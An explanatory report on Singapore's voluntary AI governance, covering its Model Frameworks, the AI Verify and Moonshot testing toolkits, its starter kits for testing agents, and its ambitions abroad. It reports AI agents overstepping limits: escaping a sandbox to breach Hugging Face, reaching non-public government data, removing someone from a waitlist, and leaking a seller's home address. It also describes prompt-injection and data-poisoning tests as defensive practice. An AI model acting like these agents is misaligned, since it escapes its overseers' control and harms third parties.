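# Singapore's testing-led AI governance and its possible role in an international AI regime

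## What is Singapore's approach to governing AI?

Singapore governs artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through soft law, meaning guidance, standards and voluntary commitments that no court or regulator enforces directly. It has no general AI statute or dedicated AI regulator. Its agencies write governance frameworks for companies, build software for testing AI systems, and promote both abroad. Existing laws still apply, for example when someone uses AI to commit fraud or mishandles personal data while building an AI system.

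The approach dates from 2019, well before ChatGPT. It now has to cover AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. According to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped their testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software. Anthropic, Meta and Google soon reported break-ins by their own agents. In October, Singapore released another voluntary tool, a starter kit for testing agents.

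### Who does what

The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), under its minister Josephine Teo, sets AI policy and defends it in Parliament. An agency under the ministry, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), does most of the drafting. IMDA wrote the Model AI Governance Frameworks, or Model Frameworks, which advise companies on traditional AI (2019, revised 2020), generative AI (2024) and agentic AI (2026).

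IMDA also built AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework and open-source toolkit for checking an AI system against 11 governance principles such as fairness and robustness. Its purpose is *product assurance*, meaning testing that gives a developer, buyer or user evidence that a particular AI system works as claimed. IMDA cautions in *About artificial intelligence (AI)* that AI Verify sets no ethical standards and cannot guarantee that a system is safe or free from bias.

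The AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit subsidiary of IMDA, maintains the toolkit with industry members and accredits private testing firms. IMDA lists seven "premier" members that set the foundation's direction: IMDA itself, the Singapore company Aicadium, and the American firms Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI) evaluates AI models for safety risks. An *evaluation* is a test, or a set of tests, that measures what a model can do or how it behaves. The evaluations that matter most for international safety are those of *frontier models*, general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The institute is not a regulator and cannot order a company to hand over a model. The government gave the institute's role to an existing research body, the Digital Trust Centre, which works on it with IMDA, according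 to *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI rules run by the law firm White & Case.

Other regulators deal with AI inside their own fields:

- The Personal Data Protection Commission advises organisations on when they may use personal data to develop and run AI systems. Singapore Business Review's *PDCP expands AI privacy framework amidst data-sharing barriers* (2026) covers newer guidance on synthetic data and on federated learning, a way to train one model on several organisations' data without pooling the data.
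- The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and take effect a year later, as Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) sets out.
- The Ministry of Health and the Health Sciences Authority publish guidelines for AI in healthcare, and the authority registers medical devices that contain AI.

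The term "soft law" covers guidance that differs in force. The financial guidelines are not a statute, but they state what a supervisor expects, and a bank will be more reluctant to ignore the body that licenses it than a retailer will be to ignore a Model Framework.

The prime minister chairs a National AI Council, which sits above all of these. Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore* entry describes it as an inter-ministerial committee, announced on 12 February 2026. Its task is to give strategic direction to the national AI agenda, which is mostly about growth and adoption.

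### Why Singapore chose soft law

One reason Singapore prefers guidance to a demanding statute is its size. It has about six million people and depends on foreign companies for the most capable models. A large American or Chinese developer could withhold a product from so small a market, so a demanding statute might deprive Singaporeans of access without changing how anyone builds the model. Guidance that the same developers helped to write carries no such risk. Singapore also depends on foreign companies for hardware. CNA's *Singapore to safeguard access to critical AI infrastructure* (2026) covers new American licensing requirements on the sale of advanced chips to Singapore, and Teo's assurance in November that legitimate businesses would keep their access.

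Singapore also has a commercial reason to govern AI. It is a financial and trading hub whose customers pay partly for reliability, and the government wants the same reputation in AI. Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025), in *Governing intelligence*, interpret the launch of the first Model Framework at the World Economic Forum as a way to advertise that the country was open for AI business and to lay claim to some minimum standards. Teo made the commercial case for safety in a September 2026 post, reported by Lee (2026) in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*. Teo argued that passengers board aircraft because thousands of standards and regulations cover how people build, service and fly them, and that civil aviation would never have grown without that assurance.

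Aviation is an odd model for a government that relies on voluntary guidance, since airlines must follow safety rules. Teo said that AI will need similar arrangements "in time to come", but that the safeguards for advanced AI are still taking shape and need more research and testing first.

The ministry's answers to Parliament show the same caution about regulating early. Asked in February whether it would make content filters and watermarks compulsory for high-risk AI tools, MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing. Legally requiring tools to pass a test would achieve little without agreement on what the test should be. In July MDDI (2026) added that sector guidelines may not require compliance at the outset but give agencies useful feedback for later policy. On this view, the government can try guidance first and legislate once it has seen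 the results.

Singapore also has less to lose by waiting to legislate than most democracies do. One party has dominated its politics for decades, and Allen and colleagues note that the government could impose legal measures quickly, while other legislatures may take years. It has already done so for one narrow problem, with a law against digitally manipulated content of election candidates.

Allen and colleagues also attribute the soft-law, technical style in "some (possibly large) measure" to Singapore's position between the United States and China, a reason that bears more directly on its role abroad. They assert this in passing and leave the full analysis to others. The claim is plausible because a testing method commits Singapore to much less than a statute modelled on European, American or Chinese law would, and companies from any of those places can use it.

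### The objection that voluntary rules bind only the willing

Companies can ignore a Model Framework without penalty, so its guidance may have the most effect on careful companies, which need it least because they would probably test their products anyway. Careless companies can disregard it, and people who want to do harm will not consult it.

Members of Parliament have raised this point repeatedly. In the February exchange, Cai Yinzhou also asked how the ministry would audit AI models for compliance with the Model Framework, which is voluntary. In May, Sylvia Lim, an opposition member, asked what would trigger a move from a voluntary code for agents to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors (MDDI, 2026). In July, Alex Yeo asked what risk factors or thresholds would justify regulation. The ministry gave no threshold but named three considerations: how people deploy the technology, what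 harm it may cause, and whether existing measures deal with that harm.

Teo has conceded part of the objection. In October, the minister said that developers' own safeguards, such as content filters and pre-release testing, were not enough because malicious users can turn to openly available models instead, according to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026). This is a strong argument against relying on companies' goodwill, but a weaker one for a Singaporean statute, which would have just as much trouble reaching a model that anyone can download from a server abroad.

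Defenders of the system reply that much of the law is already binding. MDDI (2025) cited broad statutes on personal data, workplace fairness and broadcasting when Andre Low, another member, asked about a plan to regulate agents. Defenders also argue that guidance can gain force without a vote in Parliament. Tech for Good Institute's *Assurance as Infrastructure* argues that frameworks "could harden into de facto requirements" if government buyers, insurers and corporate customers start to demand evidence of testing. A small software firm that wants a bank as a client would then have little choice but to provide it. This is a forecast, though, and it applies better to companies that sell to cautious customers than to those that give a chatbot away to the public.

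The strongest defence of soft law in Singapore is that it is provisional, but this defence holds only if the government acts when guidance fails. There are signs that it may act. On 7 October, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state at MDDI, told Parliament that existing guidelines and regulations already apply to AI agents, but that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). A month later, AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) reported much the same position, with no new law mentioned, only work with industry, regulators and foreign partners on safeguards and standards to support wider use of agents.

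### From the first framework to the testing measures of October 2026

Singapore's early steps were documents for companies. From 2022 the government put more effort into tests, and then into getting others to adopt them. In April 2026, for example, IMDA and the trade agency Enterprise Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which w.media's *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard* (2026) describes as the first of its kind. The October 2026 measures added accredited testers to carry out the tests. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) notes that accreditation lasts one year and covers only specific kinds of testing.

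| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Singapore releases the first Model Framework | IMDA |
| January 2020 | Second edition of the Model Framework | IMDA |
| May 2022 | IMDA releases AI Verify for an international pilot | IMDA |
| 2024 | Model Framework for generative AI | White & Case |
| 2025 | The AI Verify Foundation launches a pilot in which specialist firms test generative AI applications already in use | White & Case |
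| 2025 | An international meeting in Singapore leads to the Singapore Consensus, a document on AI safety research priorities | Lee |
| January 2026 | Model Framework for agentic AI; starter kit for testing applications built on large language models | Chee |
| April 2026 | Singapore proposes ISO/IEC 42119-8 | w.media |
| May 2026 | The AI Verify Foundation announces its accreditation programme for testing firms | Chee |
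| 7 October 2026 | The Monetary Authority issues its AI risk guidelines | Xinhua |
| 14 October 2026 | IMDA launches the starter kit for testing agents and names the first five accredited testing firms | Chee |

### What Singapore could offer an international regime

No international AI regime with a testing body exists, but Singapore would like something like it. In a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 26 September, the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, raised the idea of a UN convention on AI safeguards (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). He added that the world may need an institution to set common technical standards for AI, and gave the International Atomic Energy Agency as one example of a body with such functions. A month later, the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting serious AI incidents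 (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026).

In the week of Balakrishnan's speech, Singapore also joined more than 20 countries and the European Union in a declaration calling for binding international government oversight of frontier models. Such oversight would go well beyond anything Singapore has enacted at home. The two positions are compatible because other countries' companies build the frontier models, while Singapore's domestic guidance mostly concerns firms that use AI. Singapore's preference for voluntary rules at home is therefore a poor guide to what it would accept in a treaty.

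The great powers are further apart on AI governance. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes governance as proceeding separately through coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow US-China deal on AI incidents, and UN processes that are still new. In September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned at the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

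If some agreement on advanced AI came about anyway, Singapore could play any of three roles, which have very different requirements.

A *host* provides a place for others to meet or work, such as a conference venue, the headquarters of a new organisation, or secure premises where foreign experts run their own tests. It has to be acceptable to all the parties and able to let their people in, but it doesn't need to know how to evaluate a model. Singapore has already done some hosting through the annual forum on AI safety research that IMDA set up.

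A *tester of submitted models* examines models that a developer or government chooses to hand over. A Singaporean laboratory, with the Singapore AISI the natural candidate, would run agreed evaluations and report the results. It would need skilled staff, computing power and enough access to each model to produce meaningful results. It could find faults in the model it receives, but would have to trust that the developer uses the same model in practice.

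*Compliance verification* means checking whether a state keeps its obligations under an agreement, including when it may want to hide a breach, so a verifier can take much less on trust. The state might submit one model and train a more dangerous one in an undeclared data centre. To catch this, a verifier needs ways to look for undisclosed models and data centres, and rights of access that the state cannot withdraw. AI Verify offers little practice for this work because companies use it voluntarily.

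## What do the Model AI Governance Frameworks ask companies to do?

Singapore has written a Model Framework for each kind of AI that companies have adopted: first models that predict or classify, then systems that generate text and images, then agents. The later frameworks build on the earlier ones, so the 2020 advice still applies to an agent in 2026. To see how they fit together, suppose a bank uses a model to assess loan applications, then adds a chatbot to answer customers' questions about loans, and finally deploys an agent that can move money.

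### A loan model under the 2019 and 2020 editions

IMDA, which the law designates as the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), wrote both editions of the framework for traditional AI. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019) was meant to turn existing ethical principles into practical steps. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) added company examples and more detailed advice. The framework is intended for organisations that deploy AI at scale, not those whose office software has simply gained an AI feature.

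The advice covers four areas. The first, *internal governance*, means deciding who is responsible for a system. The bank would name the people who approve the loan model, monitor it and train the staff who use it, and would keep its board and senior managers involved. Mastercard, one of the company examples, gives each proposed AI project a risk score. A council of executives and data scientists reviews the high-risk projects, while low-risk ones go straight to development.

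*Human involvement* is about how much of a decision to leave to the system. PDPC describes three arrangements:

- Human in the loop: the system recommends and a person decides, as when a doctor uses AI to identify possible diagnoses.
- Human over the loop: the system runs while a person supervises and can take over, as a driver does with satellite navigation.
- Human out of the loop: the system decides and nobody can override it, as with automatic product recommendations.

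To choose between them, a company uses a two-by-two matrix, estimating how likely a decision is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. In the worked example, an online shop recommends food. The severity is low because customers still choose what to buy, so PDPC concludes that no human needs to check the recommendations, even if many are poor.

The matrix assigns no arrangement to high-severity decisions, but the company examples give some idea. Suade Labs, whose software interprets financial regulation, keeps a human in the loop because a wrong answer could seriously harm its clients. The ride-hailing company Grab matches drivers with passengers without a human in the loop because it makes over 5,000 matches a minute and a poor match seldom endangers anyone. Companies may also consider whether the harm is reversible and whether human review is feasible.

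A family wrongly refused a mortgage could lose its home, so the bank would probably want a loan officer to make that decision. It might automate decisions on small overdrafts, where a wrong refusal does less damage and the bank can easily correct it. The bank has to decide for itself which decisions to automate.

*Operations management* covers the data and the model. The bank should know where its data came from, look for groups missing from the data, and test the model on data it wasn't trained on. PDPC also suggests changing only an applicant's race or gender and checking that the decision stays the same. A model could pass that test and still disadvantage a group through related information such as a home address, so the bank should also compare results across demographic groups. Companies can reserve more expensive measures, such as having an outside team reproduce the model's results,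 for the features that matter most.

*Communication* means telling people that AI is involved and explaining what it did. For example, a bank could tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if their average debt had been 15% lower. The applicant could act on that, but may learn little from a description of the algorithm. If an automated decision materially affects a customer, PDPC considers it reasonable to let them ask a human to review it. Companies need not offer customers a way to opt out of AI altogether, and may withhold details of how they detect fraud.

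A company can check its own practices with the Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organisations (ISAGO), set out in IMDA and PDPC's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework*. IMDA and PDPC developed the guide with the World Economic Forum. AI Verify Foundation's *Where is your organisation on your responsible AI journey?* (2024) recommends ISAGO and an AI Verify checklist for reviewing how an organisation works, and separate software for testing the model itself.

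### A chatbot under the 2024 framework

The bank's chatbot might invent a loan condition, or reveal one customer's details to another. The bank probably didn't build the underlying model, so it knows less about the chatbot than about its own loan model. AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) deals with these problems under nine "dimensions". It is also written for policymakers, researchers and the public, so parts of it are closer to a national agenda than to instructions for a company.

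Three of the dimensions are testing, incident reporting and security. The other six are:

| Dimension | Main proposal |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Divide responsibility according to how much control each company has |
| Data | Use good-quality data, and clarify the rules on personal and copyrighted material |
| Trusted development and deployment | Follow common safety practices and disclose them, much as a food label lists ingredients |
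| Content provenance | Help people to recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks |
| Safety and alignment research | Invest more, and cooperate through AI safety institutes |
| AI for public good | Widen access, train workers and improve public-sector use |

Accountability is the most immediate of these for the bank. AI Verify Foundation bases its approach on cloud computing, where the provider secures the infrastructure and the customer secures whatever it runs on top. Similarly, a model developer could be responsible for the model's training and the bank for the documents it gives the chatbot, though the details remain open. For harms that nobody foresaw, the foundation suggests considering insurance that pays out regardless of who was at fault.

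For *testing and assurance*, the foundation recommends independent testers, as in finance and healthcare, and common standards for their work. An outside firm could ask the bank's chatbot hundreds of questions about fees and early repayment, then try to extract another customer's records. The firm would have less reason than the bank to overlook faults in a product the bank wants to launch. Without common standards, each tester could choose its own questions and pass mark, so a good result would tell customers little.

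*Incident reporting* gives companies a way to notice, report and fix failures, on the assumption that even careful companies will release faulty software. The 2020 edition already recommended a channel for complaints, but when one customer complains about a wrong fee, thousands of others may have received the same answer. The bank would have to find them, and warn the developer if the fault lies in a model that other banks also use. Reporting is voluntary under the framework, and a bank worried about its reputation may keep quiet about a failure. Wong's proposal for an international reporting pilot applies the same idea to frontier models, and would face the same reluctance.

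The *security* dimension covers a subject that the 2020 edition expressly left out, catastrophic failures caused by cyberattacks on organisations that depend heavily on AI. In 2024 AI Verify Foundation called for new testing tools and for changes to existing security frameworks, because attackers can now target the model itself. One of its examples is data poisoning. An attacker who knows when a developer will copy Wikipedia can insert false statements just beforehand. Even if Wikipedia's editors soon remove them, the developer's copy will still contain them. A bank using the model would not find the problem by checking only its own computers.

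### An agent under the 2026 framework

An agent can act on its mistakes. If a chatbot gives a customer the wrong account number, the customer may notice before paying, but an agent might already have sent the money. Teo launched a framework for agents at Davos on 22 January, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA published version 1.5 of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) on 20 May, drawing on feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it again on 5 June.

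IMDA first advises companies to *limit the agent's powers* before deploying it. Those powers depend on its "action-space" (what its tools and permissions allow it to do) and its autonomy (how far it decides its own steps). The bank could restrict payments to approved recipients, set a maximum amount and prescribe the order of the agent's steps. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to a person, department or supervising agent, and employees should not be able to give an agent greater permissions than their own.

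IMDA prefers limits built into the software to instructions in a prompt, which an agent may "forget" or an attacker may bypass. If a bank's agent must never touch savings accounts, the bank should withhold access to them, not just tell the agent to leave them alone. Version 1.5 develops this point much further than version 1.0. It also adds coverage of risks that arise when several agents interact, such as pricing agents at different companies settling on higher prices without being told to collude.

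One cautious example is OCBC, a Singapore bank whose private banking subsidiary uses agents to read customers' financial documents and draft memos on the source of their wealth. The agents extract, draft and check, but cannot start work on their own or decide whether to accept a customer. Dayos, an automation company, gives its agent more freedom in handling requests to its IT department. The agent resolves the 60% of requests that are low-risk and reversible, such as password resets. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and does not handle the riskiest 10%.

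*Keeping people accountable* means assigning responsibility inside the company and in contracts with suppliers, and requiring human approval at important points. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, but also describes setups where a person approves only payments above a set amount. It concedes that people cannot continuously watch every agent at scale, which is the same problem Grab had in 2020, but with more at stake.

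Approval also does little good if the reviewer clicks "yes" every time. Version 1.5 therefore advises companies to track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. A very low rejection rate may mean that the agent is excellent or that reviewers aren't reading its proposals, so the bank would have to check a sample of decisions to find out which.

The *technical controls* include testing the agent's whole sequence of actions, releasing it gradually and monitoring it afterwards. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, built technical controls into an agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that limits which employee records the agent may use and how much it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action and blocks any that the credential doesn't allow. The agent never sees salaries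 or bank details, so an attacker who tricks the agent cannot get them from it.

Tests can reveal faults that a company might not expect. Google and three Singapore agencies tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person would. When one helped with applications for social assistance, it often included personal details that the application did not need. In a separate test, a malicious chatbot sometimes got the agent to visit web addresses the attacker chose. The bank's agent could encounter similar instructions in an invoice.

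Sandboxed tools, which run in an isolated environment, can be less contained than these controls assume. IMDA describes them as unable to affect any other system, but a month after the June update, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped their testing environment. Isolation is still worth having, but the bank should also plan for it to fail, for instance by keeping live payment credentials out of the test environment.

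The remaining advice concerns *users*. Customers should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do with their data and money, and whom to contact when it goes wrong. Employees who work with agents need training in how agents fail. They also need enough practice to do the job themselves, since a bank cannot safely switch off its payments agent if staff have forgotten how to process payments.

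### Who follows the frameworks, and with what effect

The evidence that companies have adopted the frameworks consists mostly of named examples. The 2020 edition features eight companies, and a separate compendium describes others. IMDA lists HSBC among them for its use of AI in loan applications. Version 1.5 of the agentic framework adds more than a dozen cases, including Tencent's coding assistant and Workday's recruitment agent. Governments have also borrowed from the frameworks. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations used the same four headings as the 2020 edition in its regional guide (ASEAN (2024)).

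These examples show that large companies can work in the recommended ways, but not how many do. IMDA invites companies to submit examples that demonstrate part of the framework, so a company that tried the advice and gave up is unlikely to appear. The examples also don't show that the framework changed anyone's behaviour. For instance, GovTech, the government's technology agency, began its phased release of coding assistants in October 2025, three months before the agentic framework existed.

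There is even less evidence about the frameworks' effects. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in software licences, and the compliance company Cyber Sierra reports cutting a task of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. These gains came from using agents, and a careless company might have achieved them too. Neither the 2020 edition nor version 1.5 compares harm at companies that follow the advice with harm at companies that don't. Such a comparison would be hard to make because careful companies are more likely to adopt a framework.

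### Are the frameworks too general to fail?

The frameworks leave companies so much discretion that customers may learn very little from a company's claim to follow them. PDPC lets companies adopt the elements they find relevant and lets the definition of harm depend on context. IMDA lets each organisation judge whether the risk that remains after its safeguards is tolerable. A bank that automated every mortgage refusal could say it had rated the severity of harm as low, and the matrix has no threshold that would prove it wrong.

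The best reply is that a document written for both hospitals and clothes shops cannot set precise limits, but regulators and contracts can. In an example from the 2020 edition, the recruitment company pymetrics checks its models against the American "four-fifths rule", under which a model that selects 50 of 100 qualified men must select at least 40 of 100 qualified women. A model can clearly fail that test, and the pass mark comes from American employment practice, not from Singapore's framework.

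For the bank, the Monetary Authority can play this role through its AI risk guidelines. PDPC warns that following the framework does not amount to complying with sector rules. Contracts can play a similar role. A bank that buys a payment agent can demand a spending cap, complete logs and a performance guarantee, and can seek damages if the supplier breaks the contract. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations also remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

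This reply works better for banks than for people using free apps, who have to accept the company's terms or go without.

The criticism applies less to the agentic framework, because more of its advice describes things an outsider could check. For example, a tester can find out whether an agent is able to exceed its spending cap without approval by trying to make it do so, whereas people can argue indefinitely about whether a loan model is "human-centric".

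## How does AI Verify test an AI system?

AI Verify's testing framework is a checklist about how a company builds and runs an AI system. Its toolkit tests the model and combines the results with the checklist in one report. Companies can run the toolkit on their own computers, which keeps their code and data private, according to *AI Verify*, an explainer by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank. Companies can therefore test their own products without an outsider present.

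The toolkit suits the bank's loan model but not its chatbot or payments agent. Singapore has added separate software and two starter kits for those.

### What the company supplies

The bank provides the loan model for testing, either as a file or through a connection that lets the toolkit send applications to the model. It also provides test cases and the correct answer for each, known as the *ground truth*. The test cases could be past applications, and the ground truth would then be whether each applicant repaid. The bank may struggle to establish the ground truth, because it never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

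AI Verify Foundation's quick-start guide for version 2.0 of the toolkit covers models that sort cases into two or more categories and models that predict a number, such as the size of a loss. The data can be tables or images. The foundation's *FAQs* give a limit of 4 gigabytes for an uploaded model, and the largest language models are far bigger than that.

### The 11 principles and the process checks

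The online version of AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* contains 106 checks under 11 principles. The toolkit's software can measure aspects of three principles: explainability, robustness and fairness. Assessment of the other eight relies entirely on documents.

| Principle | What it covers | Checks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Telling people about the system and its limits | 15 | Documents |
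| Explainability | Understanding what led to a decision | 1 | Documents and software tests |
| Reproducibility | Getting consistent results that others can repeat | 10 | Documents |
| Safety | Finding and reducing risks of harm | 17 | Documents |
| Security | Protecting the system from intruders | 14 | Documents |
| Robustness | Coping with unexpected or hostile inputs | 10 | Documents and software tests |
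| Fairness | Avoiding unintended discrimination | 6 | Documents and software tests |
| Data governance | Knowing where data came from and keeping it sound | 4 | Documents |
| Accountability | Making people responsible for the system | 14 | Documents |
| Human agency and oversight | Keeping suitable human control | 9 | Documents |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | Benefiting people and the planet | 6 | Documents |

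The toolkit's own checklist is shorter. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* still gives the total as 85, the same number as in 2023.

Each check names an outcome, a process for achieving it and the evidence that the company followed the process. One transparency check in the *AI Verify Testing Framework*, for example, has the company tell the relevant people that its product uses AI, with that correspondence as the evidence. The company answers "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and can add an explanation. Since May 2025 the framework has also included checks specific to generative AI, such as whether the company labels AI-generated content.

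A process check can confirm that a document exists even if nobody follows it. The bank could have an excellent written procedure for handling complaints about its loan model and never read the complaints. An external auditor might notice this, but the bank can fill in the checklist without one.

Some checks have become looser. In 2023, the reproducibility check had companies run the same inputs repeatedly and gave a statistical limit for how far the results could differ. The 2025 text requires only that the results fall within limits the system's owner accepts. A fixed limit would make little sense for a chatbot that words its answers differently each time, but it was workable for loan models, which the new wording also covers.

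### What the software measures

The technical tests are *black-box* tests. The software gives the model inputs and studies the outputs, without examining the calculations in between.

One explainability method uses Shapley values, a game theory tool for dividing credit among players. The software estimates how much each feature, such as income, contributes to a prediction when combined with different sets of other features, and averages the results. The bank can then see which features most affect the model's predictions across all its applicants.

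To test robustness, the software alters the test cases in ways meant to change the model's predictions, then measures how far the model's accuracy falls. It can blur or otherwise distort images, for example.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023), an example report on an invented credit model, includes both kinds of result. The model's most influential features are the loan amount and income, followed by age, gender and race. A lender would want to know why race affects the model's decisions at all, but the accompanying advice covers only whether to share the list of features with stakeholders.

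The advice on robustness is more direct. Accuracy falls from 50% to 26% on the altered data, and in its commentary the foundation calls the drop large and recommends ways to reduce it. The commentary does not mention that a coin toss would also get 50% of yes-or-no predictions right. The figures only illustrate the format, but a bank that received them for a real model would need someone on its staff to notice that the model was no better than chance even on the original data.

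### A fairness test with invented figures

There are more than 20 ways to measure fairness, so the bank first has to choose one. AI Verify Foundation provides a decision tree with questions about what the company considers fair, whose treatment concerns it most, and whether the final decision depends heavily on the model. Suppose the bank cares most about creditworthy people getting loans, and a loan officer makes the final decision. The tree would then lead it to *true positive rate parity*, which compares how often the model approves creditworthy applicants from each group.

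Here is how the calculation works with invented figures:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Creditworthy applicants approved | 450 | 400 |
| Creditworthy applicants rejected | 50 | 100 |
| True positive rate | 450 ÷ 500 = 0.90 | 400 ÷ 500 = 0.80 |

The gap is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. At these rates, the model rejects creditworthy people in group B twice as often as in group A.

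The foundation recommends 100 test cases because larger samples take longer to process. But even if all 100 applicants were creditworthy and split evenly between the groups, a measured gap of 0.10 would have a margin of error of about 0.14, so it could easily be due to chance. With 500 creditworthy applicants in each group, the margin is about 0.04, and the bank can be fairly confident that the gap is real.

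### Why the report has no pass mark

The toolkit reports the bank's gap of 0.10 but does not classify it as acceptable or unacceptable. When AI Verify launched in 2022, IMDA set no thresholds because AI and the methods for testing it were changing quickly. The Future of Privacy Forum reported that IMDA planned to develop thresholds for particular contexts later.

The model would pass the four-fifths rule that pymetrics uses for hiring, since 400 is 89% of 450, but a lending regulator might be stricter.

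Measures of fairness can also conflict. Suppose the bank fixes the gap, so that the model approves 450 creditworthy applicants in each group. Suppose also that 100 applicants in group A and 400 in group B would not repay, and that the model wrongly approves 10% of them in each group. It then approves 10 bad loans in group A and 40 in group B, so about 98% of approved applicants in group A would repay (450 of 460), against 92% in group B (450 of 490). The model treats creditworthy applicants equally across the two groups, and does the same for uncreditworthy applicants, but approved applicants in group B are still less likely to repay. Software cannot determine which kind of equality the bank should prefer.

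In the example report, the foundation recommends no further action if the company considers the gap negligible.

The finished report is therefore more a record than a certificate, and readers have to decide from the results whether the system is good enough. The 71-page example gives the test results, lists the checks that its fictional company has not met under each principle, and explains the possible consequences. The company answers "Yes" to 32 checks, "No" to 29 and "Not Applicable" to 24, and still receives a complete report.

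### Testing a chatbot

A loan model gives one answer that the bank can compare with the truth, but a chatbot can word a good or bad answer in thousands of ways. The AI Verify Foundation (2024) therefore offers a separate toolkit, Project Moonshot, for large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and applications built on them.

Moonshot runs *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a method for scoring the answers. It also automates *red-teaming*, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a system misbehave. The tester connects Moonshot to the application, chooses a test and receives a report. Scoring the answers is difficult. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that companies in a pilot most often used human review and another language model as the judge, and that many of them warned that judge models need their own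 safeguards.

Moonshot provides the software, while IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) gives advice on what to test and how. The kit, released in January, is voluntary and has three steps. A company identifies the relevant risks and sets its own thresholds, runs the tests, and then assesses whether the application has met the thresholds. IMDA concentrates on five risks, which the bank could test like this:

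| Risk | A possible test of the bank's chatbot |
|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Ask about early repayment fees and compare the answers with the loan documents |
| Bias in decision-making | Change only the customer's gender and see whether the chatbot recommends a different loan |
| Undesirable content | Try to provoke abusive or unlawful answers |
| Data leakage | Ask for another customer's balance |
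| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Upload a document with a hidden instruction to ignore the bank's rules |

The bank should also check that the chatbot still answers reasonable questions. A chatbot that refuses to discuss any account would leak nothing, but customers would have no use for it.

IMDA recommends testing the finished application first, since that is what customers will use. If the results are poor, the bank can test individual components to find the cause. For example, a chatbot that quotes the wrong fee may have retrieved an outdated document or misread the current one. Updating the bank's files would fix only the first problem.

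IMDA lists existing benchmarks for some common situations, so companies do not always have to write their own tests. In January it was developing more benchmarks on Singaporean facts, Singapore's law, and content that is harmful or illegal there. It offers no standard benchmark for bias or data leakage, because these depend too much on what the application does and which data it can access.

The January kit doesn't set a universal pass mark either, but unlike AI Verify's fairness test, it has companies choose a threshold before they test. If the bank decides and records in advance that at least 98% of answers about fees must be correct, it will find it harder to accept 93% the day before launch.

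### Testing an agent

An agent can achieve what its user wanted and still do harm on the way. When IMDA launched its starter kit for agents in October 2026, its chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave three recent examples, which Chee recounts:

- An experimental OpenAI agent gained access to non-public information in an Australian government system.
- An agent booking a gym class in Australia found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waitlist.
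- Meta's Muse agent gave a Facebook Marketplace seller's home address in Canada to a buyer, and arranged for the buyer to come to the house without the seller's knowledge.

A tester who checked only whether the gym customer got a place might count the second case as a success. The new kit therefore covers the agent's actions throughout a task as well as the result. Testers look at which tools the agent used, what information it opened and what decisions it made. They also check whether it stayed within its permissions and whether the safeguards worked. This extends the advice in IMDA's January framework for agents, which was to test whether they complete tasks accurately, follow policies and use tools properly.

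AsiaOne lists four steps in the October kit, which the bank could apply to its payments agent as follows:

1. *Identify the risks.* The agent might pay a fraudster, or open customer records that it does not need.
2. *Design the tests.* The bank could give the agent a fake invoice that contains an instruction to send the money to a different account.
3. *Analyse the results and the logs.* Even if the money goes to the right place, the logs may show that the agent first tried the wrong account and that only a spending limit stopped it.
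4. *Monitor and retest.* The bank would keep watching the agent after launch, and repeat the tests when it gives the agent a new tool.

The third step requires complete logs that the agent cannot alter. It is also slow. One payment may involve dozens of actions, and a person has to decide which were acceptable, since an unusual action may be a sensible way around an obstacle.

More than 20 companies that deploy or test agents, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel, helped develop the kit, along with government agencies and the Singapore AISI. IMDA plans to update it as practice improves.

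### What the tests miss

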